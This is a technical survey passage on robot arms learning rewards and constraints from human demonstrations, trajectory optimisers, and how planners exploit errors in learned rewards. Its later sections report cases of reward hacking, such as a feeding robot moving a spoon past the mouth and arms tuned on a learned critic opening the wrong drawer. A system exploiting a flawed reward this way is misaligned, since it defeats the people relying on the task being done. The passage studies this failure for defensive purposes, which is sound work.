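Their reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot learns the weights for height above the table, distance to the obstacle, which side of the obstacle the path takes, and speed. The researchers set the weights for path length, collision avoidance and a default speed by hand. After each demonstration, the robot compares the person's trajectory with its own plan:

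new weights = old weights + α · (features of the person's trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory)

If the person carries the object higher than the robot had planned to, the weight on height goes up by an amount that the learning rate α controls. The learned weights still make sense when the obstacle moves, because two of the path features describe the position relative to the obstacle.

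The planner chooses a single point between the start and the goal, and a standard routine draws a smooth curve through all three. The search therefore covers three coordinates, instead of one in the cup example. The planner then divides the path into segments and sets a duration for each, within speed limits. Avaei and colleagues separated the two steps because path and speed interfere with each other when the planner optimises them together. A reward for high speed led to longer paths. A region with a high reward made the arm slow down, because spending more time steps there increased the total. This can happen with any reward summed over states, including Mehta and Losey's.

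Fourteen people taught the arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle, in three scenes with different combinations of start, goal and obstacle position. In the first experiment they chose their own preferences, and most were satisfied with the robot's motion in the new scenes without further teaching. In the second, they demonstrated the same three preferences in every scene, but the robot learned from only one scene. On average, its paths were 14%, 20% and 17% of the start-to-goal distance away from the person's own. Decoy paths, each designed to ignore one of the preferences, were 23% to 39% away.

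Avaei and colleagues read these figures as slightly worse accuracy in the two shorter scenes, but the start-to-goal distances were 1.08, 0.74 and 0.88 m, so the average error was about 15 cm in all three. Participants rated the robot's paths clearly higher than the decoys, so this error was acceptable to them, but it might be too large next to a laptop. The user study didn't include a rival method, but the researchers compared their method with one in simulation, moving the start, the goal or the obstacle nine times. Their method always passed on the side that the person had demonstrated, while the rival, which reproduces the shape of the demonstrated motion, did not reliably preserve the preferences.

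When collision avoidance was a reward term, the best-scoring path could briefly hit the obstacle if a person had taught a strong preference for staying close to it. Increasing the collision weight only partly helped, because beyond a certain point it interfered with the preferences the robot was supposed to learn. With a hard constraint, a strong preference could bring the path right up to the safety margin but not across it. The planner works with the gripper's position, not joint angles, and doesn't check whether the arm can follow the chosen path.

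### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

People sometimes follow rules in their demonstrations that nobody has written down. Several methods try to recover these rules. They usually assume that the robot already knows the person's reward. If the person passes up a motion with a higher reward, the robot concludes that some rule must forbid it.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) builds on the noisy-rationality formula. A rule removes the trajectories it forbids from the options, which makes each remaining trajectory more likely. The method searches for the rule that makes the demonstrations most likely without forbidding any of them.

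In the cup example, suppose the robot knows only the movement cost, considers the six paths in the first section's table and assumes β = 10. It would then expect a person to choose h = 0.3 only 6.7% of the time. A rule that forbids anything closer than 0.3 m raises the probability to 78%, so it seems to explain the choice well. But also forbidding 0.4 and 0.5 raises it to 100%, because forbidding everything the person didn't do always fits the data best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small rule at a time and stop when the fit improves too little.

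That leaves a deeper problem in this example, because the person chose 0.3 m as a compromise between clearance and wasted movement, not as a rule. The robot has turned this mild preference into a hard constraint, which it will satisfy even when the person would make a different compromise.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares it covered and marked three free squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it also missed a ban on one diagonal move. The move led away from the goal, so the demonstrations were unlikely to include it even without the ban. Missing the ban does no harm while the goal stays the same, but a new goal could make the forbidden move attractive. The method also finds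 a rule only if every demonstration obeys it.

Zhang and colleagues infer constraints from demonstrations, using the fact that a constraint with a nonzero multiplier affects how the person behaves. If someone choosing the best path they can stops at h = 0.2 while the reward is still rising at 0.4 per metre, they must have reached a limit. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions generalise this reasoning by describing how the slopes of the reward and the constraints must balance at an optimum. Their method, CF-KKT, also makes altered copies of the demonstrations and predicts where each altered motion would lead, using a model of the robot's movement learned from the same demonstrations. It treats the copies that have a higher reward than the original as evidence of forbidden states, so nobody has to show the robot an unsafe motion.

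Mehta and Losey, who don't know the reward, draw the opposite conclusion from their altered copies of the demonstration. If a copy takes a shorter path closer to the laptop, their robot learns that the person likes that path less, while CF-KKT infers that the path would be better but isn't allowed. One demonstration isn't enough to tell which is right.

When Zhang and colleagues supplied the form of the constraint and left one number unknown, a single demonstration was enough to recover that number almost exactly for three of four simulated robots. For the fourth, the method placed the boundary at −2.05 instead of −3. In four mazes where a network had to learn the shape of the forbidden area from scratch, the learned and true areas overlapped by 71% on average (their shared area divided by the total area that either covers). The best earlier method reached 43%, even though it also had data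 that could include violations. Robots that planned with CF-KKT's learned constraints spent 4% to 9% of their time in truly forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. CF-KKT's rate is still too high for a learned constraint to replace the designer's own limits near a person.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that existing approaches may need many demonstrations, and tests an active alternative on a seven-joint arm. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) drops the assumption of a known reward and learns a task reward together with a separate constraint, which the robot can reuse for new tasks. This is closer to Mehta and Losey's setting, where the robot starts without a reward. But learning both makes the ambiguity worse because, as Liu and colleagues note, many combinations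 of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations.

An apparent rule may also come from the way the person had to teach. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers skilled people whose controls force them to take inefficient paths. A method that assumes every detour is deliberate could infer a task rule from a path that only reflects the limits of the controls.

Even a correctly inferred constraint may apply only to the robot that provided the demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, methods that infer constraints from demonstrations recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set of failures themselves, such as touching a tree. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s that can brake at 2.5 m/s² needs 5 cm to stop. One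 that brakes half as hard needs 10 cm, so its safe demonstrations will stay further from an obstacle when the arm is moving straight towards it at that speed.

Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated vehicles steering around the same round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. The inferred forbidden region was larger for the vehicle with weaker controls, as the proof predicts. A more agile robot that inherits that region will take unnecessary detours and may have no path that satisfies the constraint. A region learned from a very agile robot is close to the true set of failures, so a slower robot can use it if its planner accounts for the robot's stopping distance. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several robots that move differently and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, but they haven't tested this.

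## Solving for the trajectory

Mehta and Losey's method works with any optimiser that can handle constraints. For their experiments Mehta and Losey chose sequential quadratic programming (SQP), which replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones. It starts from a guessed trajectory and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the slope and curvature of the reward at the current trajectory, and build a quadratic function that matches them.
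2. Replace each constraint with a linear function that matches its value and slope at the same point.
3. Find the step that maximises the quadratic function without breaking the linear constraints.
4. Take that step, or a shorter one if the full step doesn't improve the real reward enough, and start again.

In symbols, the third step finds the change d to the trajectory that solves

maximise g · d + ½ dᵀBd subject to c + Jd ≤ 0

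Here g is the slope of the reward, B is its curvature, c holds the current values of the constraints (negative when there is room to spare), and J holds their slopes. This is a quadratic program. If the quadratic curves downwards in every direction, the program has a single best step, which standard software finds quickly. The solver stops when the best step is close to zero.

### The cup example, step by step

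Suppose the solver has the person's true reward and starts from h = 0.1. The slope there is 1.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the curvature is −4, so the quadratic model of the reward is

−0.88 + 0.8d − 2d²

This is highest at d = 0.8/4 = 0.2, which takes the cup to h = 0.3, the best path. One step is enough because the true reward is quadratic between 0 and 0.4.

Starting from h = 0.5 shows why the fourth step matters. The cup is outside the circle around the laptop, so the model includes only the movement cost. The model's slope is −2, and the full step of −0.5 puts the cup directly over the laptop. The predicted gain is 0.50, but the real gain is only 0.02. A cautious solver rejects this step and tries half of it, which moves the cup to h = 0.25. The real gain is then 0.195, against a predicted 0.375. The next step moves the cup to h = 0.3.

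With the shelf from the previous section back in place, h can't exceed 0.2, but the other side of the laptop is still open. From h = 0.1, the solver can now increase h by at most 0.1. The model is still rising at h = 0.2, so the step stops at that limit, with a score of −0.82.

### How the solver knows it has finished

The KKT conditions, which CF-KKT uses to infer limits from a person's behaviour, also tell a solver when to stop. They hold at an optimum, provided that the reward and constraints are smooth there and the constraints are reasonably well behaved. For a reward R and constraints c_j ≤ 0, each with a multiplier μ_j, there are four:

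| Condition | In words | At h = 0.2, with the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| ∇R = Σ μ_j ∇c_j | Any remaining slope in the reward points into a limit | 0.4 = 0.4 × 1 |
| c_j ≤ 0 | The trajectory satisfies every constraint | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| μ_j ≥ 0 | Loosening a limit never lowers the best score | μ = 0.4 |
| μ_j · c_j = 0 | A limit that the trajectory doesn't touch has no influence | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, which contains the slope with respect to each variable. The fixed start and goal are equality constraints, so they add similar terms to the first condition, but their multipliers can be positive or negative. If the solver's best step is zero, the current trajectory meets all four conditions. In practice, solvers accept a small error in each condition.

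### Local optima and several starts

The KKT conditions depend only on the reward and constraints at the trajectory itself, so a trajectory can meet them without being the best one overall. If the solver starts at h = −0.1, on the open side of the laptop, the slope is −0.8 and one step takes the cup to h = −0.3, which scores −0.80. The path at h = 0.2 scores slightly lower, at −0.82. Both paths meet the KKT conditions and are local optima, meaning that no nearby path is better. A solver at 0.2 can't reach −0.3 by a series of small improvements, because the paths in between go over the laptop and score as low as −0.98.

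The most obvious starting guess, a straight line, can be the worst. At h = 0 the slope is 1.2 on one side and −1.2 on the other. A solver that averages the two gets zero, so it stops and leaves the cup above the laptop.

The usual remedy is to run the solver from several starting trajectories and keep the best result. Schulman, Duan and colleagues (2014) measured how much this helps in *Motion planning with sequential convex optimization and convex collision checking*. Their planner, TrajOpt, planned movements between pairs of positions in cluttered rooms for the seven-joint arm of a PR2 robot. It solved 84.3% of 198 problems from a single straight-line start, and 99.0% from four starts, each passing through a different arm position chosen by hand. The average time for a successful plan rose from 0.21 to 0.31 seconds. With 18 joints, including both arms, the torso and the base, several starts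 raised the success rate from 73% to 88%.

These figures measure whether TrajOpt found a path without collisions. With a learned reward, a bad initial trajectory may instead lead to a safe path on the side of the laptop that the person dislikes, which a collision check would not detect. Trying several initial trajectories also makes the solver more likely to find a place where the learned reward is mistakenly high.

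### What a neural reward adds

The formula for the cup example gives the slope directly. With a neural reward, the software computes the slope by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers and applies the chain rule at each one. The same method is used to train networks, where it computes how the score changes with the weights. In planning, the weights stay fixed and it computes how the score changes with the arm's position.

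Curvature is less informative. Mehta and Losey's networks use leaky rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and shrink negative ones. Their raw output z is therefore made up of flat facets joined at creases, like a cut gemstone, and has no curvature within a facet. All the curvature comes from the tanh function that turns z into a score:

slope = (1 − tanh² z) ∇z

curvature = −2 tanh z (1 − tanh² z) ∇z ∇zᵀ

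This curvature has the opposite sign to z. In a bad state, where z is negative, the quadratic model curves upwards and has no highest point, so a solver that used it without limiting step size would take an infinitely long step. The formula also gives curvature in only one direction per network, so three networks cover at most three of an arm's seven joint directions. Many solvers estimate the curvature from how the slope changes between steps instead of relying on its exact value.

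The tanh function keeps scores from growing without limit in training, but it also creates flat regions that make planning harder. It passes on 42% of the raw slope at z = −1 and only about 1% at z = −3. Suppose the starting path takes the cup over the laptop and all three networks give that state a raw output of −3. The score is −0.995, close to the worst possible, but the slope is so small that the solver may treat the KKT conditions as met and stop. Starting from one of the person's demonstrations would help, because the networks should give it a high score.

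Mehta and Losey's reward also scores each state separately. For a path with 19 free waypoints and seven joints, the matrix of second derivatives has 133 × 133 = 17,689 entries, but only 931 can differ from zero, because moving one waypoint doesn't affect the score of another. This saves computation, but only a constraint, such as the previous section's speed limit, can stop the optimiser from moving neighbouring waypoints towards different peaks in the reward.

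### TrajOpt and collisions

Mehta and Losey mention TrajOpt as another way to solve their problem. It works much like SQP, and its main contribution is how it handles obstacles. For each part of the arm near an obstacle, it finds the closest pair of points and the direction between them. It then holds that direction fixed and predicts how the distance will change as the joints move. If the cup is at h = 0.1, the direction points away from the laptop towards positive h, so the step pushes the cup further that way, while at h = −0.1 the step pushes it towards negative h. This is why the starting path usually determines which side of an obstacle the arm passes.

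The previous section described a path that kept every waypoint 0.4 m from the laptop but passed 0.31 m from it in between. TrajOpt can detect the closer pass because it checks the region that each part of the arm sweeps through between two waypoints. This takes about twice as long as checking the waypoints alone, but it lets the planner use only a few waypoints, with 11 time steps for the PR2's arm. The computed region is slightly too small when a part rotates. Schulman and colleagues ignored this error because it was well under 1 cm in their problems.

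TrajOpt turns collision limits into penalties and repeatedly multiplies their weight by 10 until the path satisfies them. In the cup example, getting the full 0.4 m of clearance required a penalty weight of at least 1.6. If TrajOpt started with a weight of 1, its first answer would be h = 0.25. It would then raise the weight to 10 and reach h = 0.4 exactly.

TrajOpt's penalty grows in proportion to the violation. A squared penalty is smoother, but the resulting path never quite reaches the limit. For example, if h must be at least 0.4, a penalty of 5(0.4 − h)² puts the best path at h = 0.286, and raising the weight from 5 to 50 only brings it to 0.385.

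Two random-sampling planners from a standard library solved about 84% and 83% of the same arm problems. Their paths averaged 1.55 and 1.63 times the length of the shortest path any planner found, compared with 1.14 for TrajOpt with several starts.

### ALTRO and the augmented Lagrangian

Howell, Jackson and Manchester (2019), in *ALTRO*, keep the squared penalty and correct its error by adding a multiplier λ. For the same clearance limit, the solver minimises

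2h² + λ(0.4 − h) + 5(0.4 − h)²

and then increases λ by 10 times the remaining violation. This combination is an augmented Lagrangian. Starting from λ = 0, the first four rounds give h = 0.286, 0.367, 0.391 and 0.397, while λ climbs towards 1.6, the multiplier that the previous section found for this limit. The penalty can stay moderate, which avoids the numerical trouble that very large weights cause. ALTRO does raise the penalty gradually to speed things up, and finishes with a separate stage that removes the last small violations.

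ALTRO also plans the motor commands and simulates how the robot will respond, whereas Mehta and Losey plan only positions. This helps when momentum or motor strength limits the motion. On most of the benchmark problems, ALTRO was 2 to 5 times faster than two general-purpose solvers, one of which uses SQP. It also found a path for a simulated seven-joint arm among obstacles, where the other two failed, but took 9.2 seconds, a long wait for a person who has just corrected the robot. The general-purpose solvers did considerably better on problems that also rewarded finishing the motion quickly. They solved one parking task in less than 0.2 seconds, compared with 5.0 for ALTRO.

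### Methods that need no slopes

Creases and flat regions in the reward cause less trouble for methods that need only its value, such as model predictive path integral control (MPPI). According to *Real-Time QP Solvers* (2025), a review of fast solvers for legged robots, controllers of this kind test thousands of randomly altered command sequences and take a weighted average of them, and the problem doesn't have to be convex.

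Averaging can produce a bad path when there are two good routes. If half the weight falls on paths with h = 0.3 and half on paths with h = −0.3, the average is h = 0, which goes straight over the laptop. Keeping the random changes small avoids this, but then the method searches only near its starting path, as SQP does.

Rapidly exploring random trees (RRT) sample arm positions to grow collision-free branches from the start and the goal until the two trees meet. *Ultrafast Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning via Differential Flatness* (2026) reports that recent collision-free planners of this general kind take microseconds to milliseconds. These planners don't consider whether the person would like the route, so an engineer has to apply the learned reward afterwards, for example by using the route as the starting point for an optimiser.

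### Planners on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) can improve many trajectories at once, so using several starts takes little extra time. cuRobo's *Technical Report* (2023) describes a planner that combined simple optimisation methods with many parallel starts and solved difficult problems within 50 milliseconds on average. One of its successors, described in *cuRoboV2-Fast* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) and released in November 2026, is much faster. It plans a motion for a seven-joint arm carrying a 3 kg load in 4.4 milliseconds on a high-end desktop GPU and in 26 milliseconds on a small computer that can be built into a robot.

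The planner first tries a straight line and uses an RRT if it needs a better route, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds. It then adjusts a smooth curve defined by a few control points, so there are fewer numbers to choose. Finally, it keeps the path fixed and works out how fast the arm can follow it within its limits on speed, acceleration and motor torque. In this last stage, the solver uses the fourth KKT condition directly by keeping a positive margin to every limit and driving the product of each margin and its multiplier towards zero.

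None of this guarantees the best overall trajectory, and the timings don't include a learned reward. Each plan evaluates 972 arm positions in each of 75 rounds of optimisation, or about 73,000 in total, and Mehta and Losey's three networks would have to score all of them. The networks are small and a GPU could score many positions in parallel, so the extra time might be modest, but Sundaralingam and colleagues didn't test this.

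A GPU isn't always the fastest choice. VAMP, a sampling planner that runs on an ordinary processor, combined with a separate timing step, was 1.7 times faster than cuRoboV2-Fast on the 3 kg task. However, it succeeded less often, and its time excluded finding joint angles for the target. In *Scaling Nonlinear Optimization*, Viljoen, Haffner and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a widely used constrained solver so that one GPU could handle hundreds of problems together, but it achieved only 31% to 70% of the throughput of 64 copies of the original on a 64-core processor. Its advantage is that data can stay on the GPU when the rest of the system, such as a reward network, already runs there.

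### Scoring a fixed pool of motions

The simplest approach is to prepare a pool of motions, discard any that break a constraint, score the rest and choose the one with the highest score. It needs no gradients and can't get stuck in a local optimum. Scoring 1,000 motions of 21 states each requires 21,000 evaluations, less than a third as many as a cuRoboV2-Fast plan requires. Mehta and Losey used a pool of this size in simulation, though only to choose which motions to ask people about. They generated the pool by picking random goals and making noisy trajectories to each.

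The result can only be as good as the best motion in the pool. If the cup's options are h = −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the best has a regret of 0.02. The number of possible motions soon becomes too large to cover. In an example from a University of Washington lecture on path libraries for vehicles, choosing among seven steering angles at each of five moments gives 16,807 paths. Three options for each of the arm's 133 numbers would give about 10⁶³ motions. An arm's pool therefore has to consist of variations on a few sensible motions. An engineer can also choose the best motion from the pool and refine it with SQP.

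| Method | Needs the reward's slope? | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQP | Yes | Smooth rewards with a few clear limits | Finds only a nearby optimum |
| TrajOpt | Yes | Arms moving among obstacles of known shape | Finds only a nearby optimum |
| ALTRO | Yes | Tasks where momentum or motor strength matters | Slow for an arm among obstacles |
| MPPI | No | Rewards with creases or jumps | Can average two good routes into a bad one |
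| RRT | No | Finding a way through clutter | Ignores the learned reward |
| Fixed pool | No | Tasks with a modest range of sensible motions | Can't return a motion outside the pool |

### Generating the problem with a diffusion model

A learned model can also supply the starting trajectory, and even parts of the optimisation problem. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot hand that turns a valve or a screwdriver. If something knocks the tool or a finger slips, the robot has to select which fingers keep their grip and which let go and take a new one. Each choice gives a different set of constraints. Solving the problem for every choice and comparing the results took 90.4 seconds for the valve and 22.7 seconds for the screwdriver.

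Kumar and colleagues saved the solutions and trained a diffusion model on them. This type of model generates new examples by gradually removing noise from random numbers. When the hand needs to recover, the model proposes which fingers should move, a target position and a starting trajectory. An optimiser then refines the trajectory while enforcing the constraints. Planning a recovery took 7.0 seconds for the valve and 8.2 for the screwdriver.

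Kumar and colleagues also tried using a learned score directly as the objective. They trained a separate diffusion model on normal turning to estimate how typical a situation is, and used MPPI to search for motions that would raise this estimate. In simulation, this version dropped the screwdriver in 96% of recoveries, compared with 17% for the full method. They suggest that the score is too irregular for a sampling method to optimise well. This version also used different constraints and a different target, so the score may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method can cope with any learned reward just because it needs no gradients.

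The hand worked towards a target position rather than a reward taught by a person. For an arm beside a person, the safest part of this method to reuse is the starting trajectory, because a poor one slows the optimisation or gives a worse path but can't remove a constraint. If the model also set the constraints, it could omit one that protects the person.

### Following the plan and solving again

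Mehta and Losey's arm follows the finished plan under shared control, which lets the person take over by pushing. A simple version treats the arm as if a spring joined it to the planned position:

force = stiffness × (planned position − actual position)

At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, holding the cup 10 cm away from the plan takes 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. If the robot detects a strong push and lowers the stiffness to 50, it takes 5 newtons. The lower stiffness makes the arm safer to handle and can make corrections more accurate, because someone who wants to move the cup by 20 cm but tires of pushing at 10 cm gives the robot a correction half as large as they intended.

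The robot records the push as a correction and retrains the three networks after the attempt, so the learned reward stays the same until then. It solves the optimisation problem again at the start of the next attempt. In the user study it would have needed a new trajectory anyway, because participants moved the goal between attempts.

The previous plan is a natural starting point, since the reward has usually changed only a little, but it can keep the arm on the wrong side of an obstacle. Suppose the robot had planned h = 0.3 and the person moved the cup across to −0.3. Even if the retrained reward is now higher on that side, a solver that starts from the old plan may stay at a lower peak near 0.3. Also starting the solver from the person's corrected motion gives it a way to reach the side they chose.

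## Checking for errors in the reward that the optimiser exploits

A perfect solver returns the trajectory with the highest learned score. That score is the true reward plus some error, so a trajectory can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. The more trajectories the solver can reach, the more likely it is to find an overestimated one.

If the reward model scored each of the six paths in the first section's table either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chance, the errors would average out to zero. But the path with the highest learned score would be overrated at least 31 times in 32, and one time in 32 it would be the straight path over the laptop. A planner that chooses 133 numbers has far more ways to pick an overrated path than one that chooses among six.

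Engineers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which it didn't see in training. This can miss errors that the planner will exploit. If a model ranks 999 motions perfectly but puts one terrible motion above them all, it gets at most 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong. Its accuracy is at least 99.8%, but a planner that picks the highest-scoring motion picks the terrible one every time. Held-out data also usually come from the same source as the training data, while the planner can propose motions unlike any in either set.

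Accuracy is still worth measuring. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained robots on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying quality, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the resulting robot's performance. Low accuracy therefore suggests that the robot will perform poorly, but an accurate model can still have errors where the planner will find them.

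### When the lessons fit two different rewards

Some errors come from the teaching. Suppose the laptop stays at (0.5, 0) in every lesson. The robot could learn a reward that penalises being close to the laptop, or one that penalises being close to that spot on the table. Each demonstration, correction and ranked motion gets the same score under both rewards, so the robot can't distinguish them from further lessons with the laptop in the same place.

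Now someone moves the laptop 30 cm sideways, to (0.5, 0.3). The best path is h = −0.1, which just clears the circle around the laptop and scores −0.52. A robot that learned to avoid the old spot still prefers h = 0.3 or h = −0.3, and rates them equally. If it takes h = 0.3, the cup passes directly over the laptop. The true reward is then −1.16, a regret of 0.64, compared with a regret of 0.18 for the robot in the first section that had no laptop feature.

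Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general version. A reward is partially identifiable if several rewards would produce exactly the same data, however much of it there is. This does no harm if they all lead to the same result. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result the engineer wants, such as the best path. The data are sufficient if, for any two rewards,

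f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the cup example this holds as long as the laptop stays where it is, and fails when it moves.

Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward. Unlimited noisy choices between whole motions that follow the noisy-rationality formula determine the reward, except for changes that shift every motion's total by the same amount and the rewards of transitions that the robot could never reach. Mehta and Losey's states include object positions, so during the lessons the robot could not reach any state with the laptop somewhere else, and the data place no limit on the rewards of those states.

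Another theorem covers changes in how the world responds to actions. Suppose a robot pushes a cup, which slides 5 cm half the time and 15 cm the other half. A reward of 1 for either outcome and a reward of 3 for the short slide and −1 for the long one both average 1, so many kinds of data can't separate them. On a slicker table where the cup always slides 15 cm, the first gives 1 and the second −1. Under the theorem, wherever the new environment responds differently, an action's average reward could be anything and still fit the data. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, so it doesn't apply to Mehta and Losey's reward, which scores each state on its own. The problem of unreachable states remains.

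Combining different kinds of teaching may not help much here. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity about the reward when each resolves something the other doesn't, but they note that most sources leave similar ambiguities if they come from the same environment. Moving the laptop between lessons would show whether the reward depends on the laptop or its location, but asking for rankings as well as demonstrations wouldn't.

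A few exceptions in the data can be enough to correct a misleading reward, if the robot asks about them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this in small grid worlds. In one, the goal has a 90% chance of being in the same cell during training, but can be elsewhere in the test. An agent whose reward was learned from randomly chosen comparisons had an average test return of 3.5. Choosing pairs by information gain, as Mehta and Losey do, gave 3.6, and Chen and colleagues' method gave 7.2. Their method picks the motion whose place in a ranked list would be most informative, and each placement yields comparisons with every other motion in the list.

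The evidence is fairly weak, with five runs per method and p-values reported only as at most 0.1. All the methods did badly in another world, where the agent had to find a particular door. The method also works only if the recorded motions include the exceptions. If the laptop never moved in any recorded motion, no question about those motions would reveal the difference.

### High accuracy, poor behaviour

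Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how badly an accurate learned reward can fail. They used simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, and they used it to label 52,326 comparisons without mistakes. They trained a small network, much like one of Mehta and Losey's, on these comparisons, then trained a robot by reinforcement learning to maximise the network's score. For comparison, they trained another robot on the true reward.

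| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned reward (robot trained on learned / true reward) | True reward (same order) | Success rate (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher than the other robot on the learned reward but much lower on the true reward. Poor training of the robots can't explain this, because the reward network gave the worse behaviour a higher score.

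The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Almost all the training motions approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance from mouth to spoon predicted the reward as well as the actual distance did. Past the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and keeps falling, so the network kept giving higher scores. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because faster joint movement came with slightly higher rewards in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, the reaching robot improved dramatically, which suggests that networks given the whole state as input risk the same kind of error. The feeding robot didn't benefit, because its error involved an input that did affect the true reward.

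In one set of experiments, errors in the labels could do great damage without lowering the test accuracy. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. A simulated running robot was an exception. Its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, and with enough comparisons the learned reward broadly agreed with the true one.

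In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learned reward still works for a robot that played no part in learning it. Usually, a robot trains on the reward while people (here, a simulated judge) compare its latest motions, so the reward and the robot improve together. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new robot on it from scratch.

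In the running task, they varied how much the original robot practised while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original robot ran better, but a new robot trained on the learned reward ran worse. At 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons involved good running. They suspect that the reward network therefore learned little about the stages between flailing and running, and gave poor guidance to a robot that couldn't yet run.

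A trajectory optimiser resembles the new robot, because it begins each problem with only the reward and a starting guess. McKinney and colleagues also found that an ensemble can help. In a small world with two rooms, the reward was for staying inside one of them. The original robots rarely visited the other room, and single networks sometimes gave it mistakenly high scores. Some new robots then earned almost no true reward. With the average of five networks, every new robot did at least as well as the original. Averaging lowers a peak that only one network has. However, this world was very simple, and extra practice in it did not noticeably worsen the new robots, although it had in the running task.

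### Reward models for tasks they haven't seen

More recent reward models learn from large collections of robot videos. They take a video and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and estimate how much of the task the robot completed. An engineer can use one model for many tasks without training it on each one, which makes its errors on new tasks especially important.

Lee and colleagues trained their RoboReward models on about 45,000 scored episodes and tested them on 2,831 episodes whose task descriptions had not appeared in training. On a scale from 1 to 5, the larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of 22 models, but its average error was 1.39 on videos from one two-armed robot.

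They also used it to train a real arm on two new tasks, with 20 test trials each. The success rate rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person judged success instead, the rates were 75% and 90%.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model, *Robometer*, on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including many failures. They tested it on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, with new scenes and camera angles, and some robots that weren't in the training data. Robometer scored 0.64 for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order, where 1 is perfect, while the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. With Robometer as the reward, a real arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

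The Robometer paper attributes the gap to RoboReward often giving top marks when the arm did the right thing to the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. Robometer was trained on mismatched videos and instructions partly to prevent this. The paper also acknowledges that the model may misjudge failures that are rare in its training data.

### CriticHack: the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes the same kind of error, and that the usual checks miss it. In their main test, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They count a wrong-object failure when the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 2 cm further out and doesn't open the middle one.

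The arm's controller is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into short sequences of movements. Luo and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations, then tuned it by reinforcement learning over 5,040 attempts, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. As a control, they tuned the same policy on the true signal, how far the middle drawer opened. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-object rate of 14.1%.

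| Reward used for tuning | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, tuning on Robometer appeared to work. The result also held on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward and no further tuning. Tuning on Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Tuning on the true signal raised success to 20.0% and wrong-drawer failures to only 10.0%.

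#### How the accuracy figure hid it

Robometer's accuracy also looked good. Luo and colleagues measured how often it scored a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the starting policy the figure was .850. Of the 424 failures, however, 352 were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these are easy to recognise. Against them the figure was .914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures it was .539, close to a coin toss. The overall figure is just the weighted average:

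(72 × .539 + 352 × .914) / 424 = .850

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher rewards to attempts that opened the middle one. Its rewards reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

#### Predicting the failure before training

The tuning turned many attempts that had achieved little into successes, and many others into wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the ideal result of tuning that penalises moving away from the original policy:

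new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

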